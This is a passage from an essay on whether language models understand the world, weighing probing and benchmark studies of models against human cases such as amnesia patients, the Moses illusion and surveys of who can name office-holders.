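F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that would fit them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

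The comparison somewhat favors that system. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so a list of positions gives the model little information about that mass, which the force depends on. But the positions do give the distance, and the formulas got that wrong too. The result is good evidence that a model can predict accurately in one task without learning a general law. It is weaker evidence that such networks cannot learn the law, and the paper cites earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design recovered the law of gravitation.

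The researchers also gave Othello models new tasks that depended on the board, such as judging which colour had more discs. Models that predicted legal moves well showed little tendency to use the board for these tasks. One model trained to draw the board often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They suggest that the model recovers only "enough of" the board to work out what can come next.

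This result is compatible with the earlier interventions because the two concern different uses of the represented board. Nanda and colleagues showed that the representation affects the model's prediction of the next move, the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues showed that it doesn't readily carry over to other tasks. Elga and Rayo's access table allows for both results, because information can be available for one purpose but not another.

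### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Large language models can often explain a rule that they then break. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. The researchers name this pattern after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

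They argue that an exam can test people's understanding of a concept because people misunderstand it in only a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule all of them out. If language models misunderstand it in other ways, a model can answer the same questions correctly without understanding the concept. The argument also applies to wrong answers, although the paper does not pursue this. A mistake that would reveal confusion in a person may have another cause in a model.

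The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They were wrong about 28% of the time when judging whether something was an example, a task where guessing would be wrong half the time. The researchers report this last result as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 because they doubled the error rate to make 1 equal to chance.

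*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling makes the results look worse than they are. The post halves all three rates, but the paper describes doubling only the first, so 40% appears to be the undoubled error rate for the other two. A better objection in the post is that the study had no human comparison group, since students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. Another is that some of the psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, which makes the correct label debatable. A human comparison would also need care because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, people in such studies often get instructions and practice trials, while models get neither.

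Mancoridis and colleagues also asked each model to produce an example of a concept and, in a separate query, to judge whether the example fit. GPT-4o disagreed with itself 32% of the time (half its reported score, which doubles the rate), compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. The difference suggests that at least this kind of inconsistency is not a fixed property of language models.

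Newer models still have related problems. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a rule that the solver must infer from a few examples. The models solved 63% to 89% of 400 well-known puzzles in the usual way. They then had to write the rule as a computer program and do four other tasks that depended on the rule, such as repairing a faulty example. They passed all five tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of a set of new ones.

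As in Kelly and colleagues' exam, some of this drop is arithmetic, because a model had to pass every task. The abstract stresses that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. On the well-known puzzles, when a model's program was correct but its answer to another task was wrong, the two agreed in only 21.1% of cases. But a wrong answer will normally disagree with a correct program, so the figure mainly rules out that the models were consistently applying a slightly wrong rule. Each task also began in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again without its earlier program.

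An outdated answer is not a case of potemkin understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues exclude single facts, such as Abraham Lincoln's year of birth, because a fact is not a general rule. A closer example is a chatbot that can explain how presidential succession works but gets a particular succession wrong after the user has described it.

### Putting presidents in order

A model could have a good timeline of presidents and still be wrong about where the present falls on it. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, tested the timeline by first asking each model when each president took office. They then shuffled the names of the presidents whose year the model gave correctly and asked it to sort them chronologically.

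GPT-4.1 put two presidents in the right order 96% of the time and five 87% of the time. The figure fell to 36% for ten names, 10% for twenty, and zero for thirty or more. Yet most of each list was in the right order. One measure of this is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. GPT-4.1's average τ for twenty names was 0.93, which means that only about seven of the 190 pairs were the wrong way round.

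The system also made errors unrelated to dates. It left out some presidents and added others who were not on the list, most often recent ones such as Barack Obama and Joe Biden. When asked to pick out presidents whose first names began with A, B or C before sorting them, it chose the right set in two of a hundred trials, and often included people whose surnames began with B.

Models that reason before answering did far better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking sorted every list perfectly, up to all 43 names, as did GPT-5 at medium and high reasoning effort. Without extended thinking, Claude was about as unreliable as GPT-4.1. Claude evidently had the facts and could compare them, but it needed intermediate steps to combine them into one list.

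The experiment is close to the original question but doesn't answer it, because the models never had to name the current president. Nor did they have to place Donald Trump after Biden, since the researchers left out Trump and Grover Cleveland, whose terms were not consecutive. Sorting presidents requires the dates of their terms, whereas naming the current one also requires today's date. A model could therefore sort every president correctly and still name a former president as the current one, so that mistake would not show that it had no timeline. To show the correct order and the mistake in one model, researchers would have to ask it for the order and for the current president, with and without giving it today's date.

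### Illegal chess moves and a proved theorem

Marcus's main example of a missing world model is chess. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but in a game that a reader sent him, it made that move. At Marcus's request, the computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and got it to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus explains that a model can imitate common openings because they appear in many records, but most positions in the middle of a game are new, and a model that doesn't track the pieces makes mistakes there.

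Losing track of a chess board is better evidence that a model lacks understanding than an outdated answer is, because the moves so far are in the model's input and the rules do not change. Still, only one kind of model has failed, and at one task. Small networks trained on chess games do track the board, so training on next-token prediction does not in itself prevent a model from doing so.

Evidence about 2026 models is thin. *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026) introduced *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of results from a website that tests language models at chess. Claude wrote the summary, which makes it a weak source for its own conclusions. It reports that only 8% of Claude Opus's moves were legal, rising to 73% when the prompt included a list of the legal moves. *ChessBench* presents the rise as proof that the model lacks an adequate internal model of the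 board. But Claude Opus still made illegal moves 27% of the time when it only had to choose from a list, and the lack of an internal board cannot explain those errors. Trouble with the notation or the answer format might account for some of the errors in both conditions.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, a success that Marcus himself welcomed. Each step of a proof has to follow from what came before, so a system that could only imitate familiar sentences would be very unlikely to contribute much to a new proof. The result is therefore strong evidence that systems like Claude can grasp the structure of at least one domain. The strength of that evidence depends on how Alpöge and Claude divided the work, and Marcus stresses the amount of human guidance.

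The proof is much weaker evidence that the system can name the current president. A proved theorem stays true, so a mathematician never has to work out which of two theorems is current. The definitions and earlier steps can also be in the prompt, and the training experiments showed that models combine facts in the prompt far better than facts stored in their weights. Conversely, a chatbot that names the wrong president has given almost no evidence about its mathematical ability.

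People tend to expect abilities to go together in machines because they often do in humans. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, warn against this expectation and collect examples of uneven performance. One model could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. Most of their examples come from models that are now old, and they judge the evidence on world models to be "at best mixed". *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defines understanding as having a mental model of a domain that is sensitive to the domain's structure. This definition allows for uneven abilities, since a system, like a person, can understand number theory and not current politics.

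### From a board to an office

When researchers changed the board position represented inside Othello and chess models, the moves that depended on it changed too. This is evidence of partial world models in a fairly strict sense, and it is enough to reject the general claim that a network trained to predict sequences cannot form and use a model of what lies behind them. The taxi and orbit studies count against the stronger claim that accurate predictions are a sign of a coherent map or a general law.

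None of these studies ran the equivalent experiment for politics. Hossain and colleagues often switched the office-holder's name by editing internal activity, but they checked only the name. In a fuller test, researchers would find the activity that represents who is president, change it, and ask the model who signs bills, who lives in the White House and who is chief justice. If the first two answers changed and the third stayed the same, the model would be using a representation of the presidency, even if the name in it was out of date.

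## People who do not know, or do not use, the same facts

Doctors have long asked patients who holds office. A patient's wrong answer, like a chatbot's, can have several causes, and doctors draw only limited conclusions from it.

### The president question in the clinic

Doctors ask who holds office as part of the mental status examination, a set of short tasks that checks a patient's alertness, attention, memory and language. The question usually tests orientation, meaning awareness of time, place and people. *Assessing cognitive function in longitudinal studies of ageing worldwide* lists "who the prime minister is" as an orientation question alongside what day it is. Doctors also ask for the city, the month and the year. *The Virtual Neurologic Exam*, a guide to examining patients by video, tells doctors to have the patient look straight at the camera, so that the patient can't read the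 answers from a phone or calendar. The doctor wants to know whether the patient has kept track of time unaided. A language model isn't designed to do this, so it would fail the test without a date in its prompt.

Examiners use such questions in different ways. The guide uses a question about current events to screen both recent memory and fluency of speech. In the case report *Obsessive–compulsive disorder*, the examiner treated naming the prime minister as general knowledge and judged the answer against the patient's social and educational background. A voice program described in *Health Professionals’ Experience Using an Azure Voice-Bot to Examine Cognitive Impairment (WAY2AGE)* asks for the name of the *previous* president.

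A wrong answer gives the doctor a reason to look further, but it does not establish dementia. *Cognitive tests to help diagnose dementia in symptomatic people in primary care* warns that education strongly affects scores on brief tests, and that some people with dementia score well above the usual cut-off. The diagnosis requires a decline from an earlier level, severe enough to interfere with daily life. *The Diagnosis of General Paralysis of the Insane*, an old medical text, told doctors to allow for a patient's education and occupation when they asked for "the names of prominent persons". A labourer who never followed politics may give the same wrong name as a retired minister who has forgotten her own successor, but only the minister has lost knowledge she once had.

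### Patients who live in an earlier year

In 1975 the neurologist Oliver Sacks met a 49-year-old former sailor, whom he called Jimmie R., at a home for the aged near New York. Gerald Ford was president. When Sacks asked what year it was, Jimmie said it was 1945 and added, "FDR's dead, Truman's at the helm". Sacks diagnosed Korsakov's syndrome, a severe memory loss that can follow years of heavy drinking. He described Jimmie in "The Lost Mariner", a 1984 essay in The New York Review of Books.

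Jimmie's mistakes were consistent with one another. He gave his age as nineteen, believed his brother was still in dental school, and drew a periodic table that stopped at uranium. He understood how Truman had come to office, since he mentioned Roosevelt's death first. He was quick and logical on intelligence tests and easily beat Sacks at checkers, but he got lost at chess because the moves took too long for his memory.

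He also doubted news that he could not remember. When Sacks showed him a photograph of the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*, Jimmie objected, "I know 'em all by name, and I don't know a Nimitz". ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture similarly treats an event's absence from memory as evidence that it did not happen. Jimmie's objection shows that his information was old, but hardly shows that he failed to understand ships.

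So far, Jimmie resembles the chatbot before the user corrects it by giving the date. But a correction did not last. When Sacks held up a mirror, Jimmie panicked at the grey-haired man in it, and two minutes later he had forgotten both the mirror and Sacks. He did keep some memories from after the year he thought it was. He had stayed in the navy until 1965, and the word "satellite" in a headline once prompted him to mention tracking satellites from a ship, which he had done in the 1960s. The headline worked as a cue, much as a date does for some models.

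Sacks's account may not be fully reliable. Psychiatric Times' *In Memoriam, Epilogue* (2026) discusses Rachel Aviv's report in *The New Yorker* that Sacks admitted in his journals to "lies, falsifications" in connection with *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*, which includes this essay. The article does not single out Jimmie's case, but the argument needs better-documented patients.

Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., is the most famous of these people. In 1953 a surgeon removed tissue from both his temporal lobes to treat his seizures, destroying part of the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he could no longer recognise the hospital staff or recall the day's events. He kept his personality and general knowledge, and could still learn new motor skills. According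 to *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I*, his IQ was 116 at age 44 and 112 at 71–72, although he had some difficulties with language.

O'Kane, Kensinger and Corkin (2004) tested whether H.M. had learned anything about people who became famous after his operation. In one experiment, they gave him a famous person's first name and asked for the surname. He supplied some of the surnames, and hints about the person helped him. In another, they asked him to pick out famous names from unfamiliar ones and say what he knew about the people. He recognised many of the famous names and could give identifying facts about some of the people. A doctor who asked him only to name the current president could have missed this knowledge.

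Other patients with amnesia can also learn new facts. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* reviews studies in which they did so when the teaching method prevented errors or made the material more meaningful, for example by putting a list of words into a vivid story. Gao and colleagues' models also learned better from stories than from bare statements, though probably for a different reason.

Two further patients show how much amnesia can vary. K.C. lost nearly all of his hippocampus after a motorcycle accident in 1981. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that his intellect and language were intact and that he largely kept the general knowledge he had before the accident, but could not relive any event from his own life. LSJ, an artist, lost much of her general knowledge as well. *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia* reports a test in which she judged whether each name on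 a list was that of a US president. She got 69% right in one session and 76% in another, compared with 97% for healthy people and about 50% for someone guessing. The presidents she failed to recognise included Carter, Clinton and Obama. Failing to recognise a name is better evidence of lost knowledge than failing to recall one, so LSJ's errors look more like knowledge gaps than recall failures.

### Healthy people who overlook what they know

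Healthy people also fail to use facts they know. In the standard example, people are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Such cases matter because a critic could dismiss amnesia, which involves brain damage, as poor evidence about systems in good working order.

Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* summarises the original experiments, by Erickson and Mattson, who warned participants that some questions might be distorted and unanswerable. Even so, 52.3% of the answers to four such questions missed the distortion. The rate fell to 26.5% in a second experiment, where participants judged statements as true or false and the wrong name came at the start ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark"). That experiment changed both the format and the word order,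 so the result does not show which change helped. The usual explanation is that people check a word only roughly against its context, and Moses, as another Old Testament figure, fits well enough.

The Moses illusion resembles a recall failure, because the person knows the fact and can produce it when the question is asked differently. It is much less like a chatbot stating the new fact and then failing to use it. People who answer "two" have not noticed anything wrong with the question, whereas Copilot gave the date of Pope Francis's death and still called him the current pope.

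The continued influence effect is a closer match. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* defines it as the influence that information still has on people's memory, reasoning and decisions after an explicit retraction. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual experiment. Participants read 10 to 15 statements about an unfolding event, including an early one that suggests a cause and a later one that corrects it. The researchers then ask questions that require inferences about the event, and check whether participants remember the correction. In Johnson and Seifert's well-known version, the event was a warehouse fire, and the early statement suggested that carelessness caused it. Participants kept using this explanation even when they demonstrably remembered the correction.

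How often people fail to use a correction they have read depends heavily on the story. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* compared stories about a warehouse fire and a van crash. Some participants read only a correction, while others also learned that the original claim had been an error or a lie.

| Participants who remembered the correction but still referred to the withdrawn claim | Warehouse fire | Van crash |
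| --- | --- | --- |
| Correction only | 65% | 22% |
| Correction, with the claim explained as an error | 81% | 25% |
| Correction, with the claim explained as a lie | 50% | 18% |

These figures count anyone who referred to the withdrawn claim at least once, so they do not mean that 65% of people reasoned from it throughout. In the van crash story, 65% to 77% of participants remembered the correction and never used the claim. The effect is also less certain for opinions about people. *Did he or didn't he?* found mixed evidence for it in three experiments. These used statements about a man named John, one of which the researchers later retracted in some conditions.

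A participant who remembers the correction but still blames the fire on the withdrawn cause somewhat resembles the inconsistent chatbot, which names Trump as president but predicts that Biden will sign the bill. But the withdrawn claim was never true, whereas Biden was once president. A correction may also remove an explanation without offering a new one, which gives readers a reason to fall back on the old cause. The news that Trump has taken office replaces one name with another, so a person should find it easier to use than such a correction.

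### How many adults can name office-holders

Many people give no name at all, and a survey can help show whether they have confused two office-holders or never learned the fact. YouGov's *Just 60% of Lib Dem voters can identify Davey by name* (2025) reported on a poll that showed Britons photographs of party leaders and asked who they were. Nearly nine in ten could name Keir Starmer, the prime minister, while 62% could name Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition, and 37% could name Ed Davey of the Liberal Democrats.

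Only 9% could name Carla Denyer, then co-leader of the Green Party, while 80% gave no answer. People who named the wrong person typically named a previous Green leader, such as Caroline Lucas or Siân Berry. They seem to have given outdated answers, though some may have misidentified the face in the photograph.

Americans do well when they only have to recognise a name. In September 2025, Pew Research Center (2026) gave adults the name of their state's governor and asked them to choose that person's position from a list. 80% chose correctly, 14% were not sure, and about 4% chose another office. According to WPR's *Americans Don’t Know Much About How State Government Works*, an older Johns Hopkins University survey found that a third of respondents could not name their governor and fewer than 20% could name their state legislators. The surveys differ in date and sample, but part of the gap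 probably comes from the question format. The chatbots in the Stanford audit also did better when they had a list of options.

Pew also asked which party controlled the Senate. The Republicans had taken control that January, and 73% of adults knew this. Another 21% were not sure, and 5% chose the Democrats, who had been in control until eight months before the survey. Some of that 5% may have been guessing, because the survey offered only two parties.

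People who take little part in public life were less likely to know the political facts they were asked about, but most of those who didn't know said so. Pew Research Center's *Highly engaged Americans know more about politics* (2026) divides adults into four groups by how they engage with news, politics, religion and their communities. In the least engaged group, 59% knew which party controlled the Senate, 37% were unsure and 4% were wrong. In the group it calls "mobilizers", 9% were unsure and 7% were wrong. Mobilizers were also wrong about the governor's post more often than the least engaged (9% compared with 4%).

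Answering "not sure" usually suggests a knowledge gap. Nobody would infer from it that the person doesn't understand what a governor is. Some people who give this answer might have remembered with a hint, but a survey that gives them only one chance to answer cannot detect such recall failures.

Questions about institutions test understanding better than questions about names do. In an August 2026 survey of 1,034 US adults, 35% could not name the executive, legislative and judicial branches (Rozansky, 2026, *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government*). Someone who knows the president's name but has never heard of a separate judiciary understands government less well than someone who knows about the judiciary but not the president's name. Still, some people may understand that courts can overrule a president without remembering the word "judicial".

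### What the human cases can and cannot establish

The experiments on healthy people refute the rule that anyone who knows a fact but fails to use it does not understand the matter. Erickson and Mattson's participants knew the story of Noah, yet they overlooked the wrong name in about half their answers to the distorted questions. The distinction between competence and performance allows for such lapses. A critic can adopt the weaker rule that people who understand something will *usually* use what they know about it, but how strongly that rule holds varies by task.

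The likelihood ratio gives a way to measure this. Its numerator, the probability of failure without understanding, cannot be more than 1. If we assume that participants in these experiments understood the material, the failure rates estimate the denominator. The ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 divided by the failure rate:

| Failure | Rate in people | Highest possible ratio | Highest probability of no understanding, starting from 50% |
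| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using the withdrawn cause, warehouse fire | 65% | 1.5 | 61% |
| Missing the wrong name, open question | 52.3% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Missing the wrong name, true or false | 26.5% | 3.8 | 79% |
| Using the withdrawn cause, van crash | 22% | 4.5 | 82% |

The two rates for withdrawn causes come from participants who received only a correction. The table applies to judgements about people. If someone falls for the Moses question, we should hardly change our opinion of whether they understand the story of the ark. We can't apply the same numbers to a language model, because nobody knows whether a model that understood the story would fail as often as a person does.

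The human cases also do not show that language models understand anything. A sleeping historian and a stone both fail to name the president, but only the historian understands politics. We know she does from other evidence, such as what she says and writes when awake. We have similar evidence about H.M., because researchers repeatedly tested his intelligence after his operation, and about Erickson and Mattson's participants, who had the relevant knowledge. A defender who says a chatbot is like these people needs comparable evidence about the chatbot.

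Such evidence is harder to get from ordinary tests. As Mancoridis and colleagues warn, models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, so a high exam score might be weaker evidence about a model than it would be about H.M. Experiments that change a model's internal board, or put new facts in its prompt and check its inferences, are better evidence because we can interpret the results without assuming that the model's errors are like ours. They support a claim of understanding only for what they test.

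The causes of error differ too. Jimmie had damaged brain tissue, and people who miss the name Moses do not read closely enough. A chatbot may name an old president because its training ended too early, because the older name is more probable, or because its software did not run a search. None of these has an exact human counterpart. People and chatbots also differ in how they answer. People in Pew's survey were about four times as likely to say they were unsure who controlled the Senate as to give the wrong party, whereas the assistants in the broadcasters' 2025 study hardly ever declined to answer. However, Pew offered "not sure" as an option, which makes it easier to choose.

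### People rarely go back to the old name

Critics have a stronger reply to the human comparison. A healthy adult who hears that Starmer has replaced Sunak may say "Sunak" once out of habit, but will usually accept the correction and get the name right the next day, whereas chatbots can need the same correction in every conversation. This seems right from everyday experience, but the experiments on continued influence do not measure it directly, because they test whether people use a withdrawn claim in their reasoning. When researchers asked participants about the correction itself, at least 88% in every group remembered it.

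The strength of this reply depends on when the chatbot goes back to the old name. If it does so in a new conversation, its weights have not changed and the correction is no longer in its input. The chatbot is then more like H.M. than like a forgetful adult. It cannot form lasting memories, which is a serious limitation and means that it fails Marcus's requirement that a world model be updatable. But H.M.'s case shows that a person can have this limitation and still understand a great deal.

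Amnesia does not excuse a chatbot that reverts to the old answer while the correction is still in its input. Even Jimmie could follow a conversation for about a minute, and a model can process its whole input at once. Healthy people seldom make this mistake with something as simple as a name, so it is much better evidence of a lack of understanding than an outdated answer given when the correction is not in the input. The larger models that Walters and colleagues tested also rarely made this mistake.
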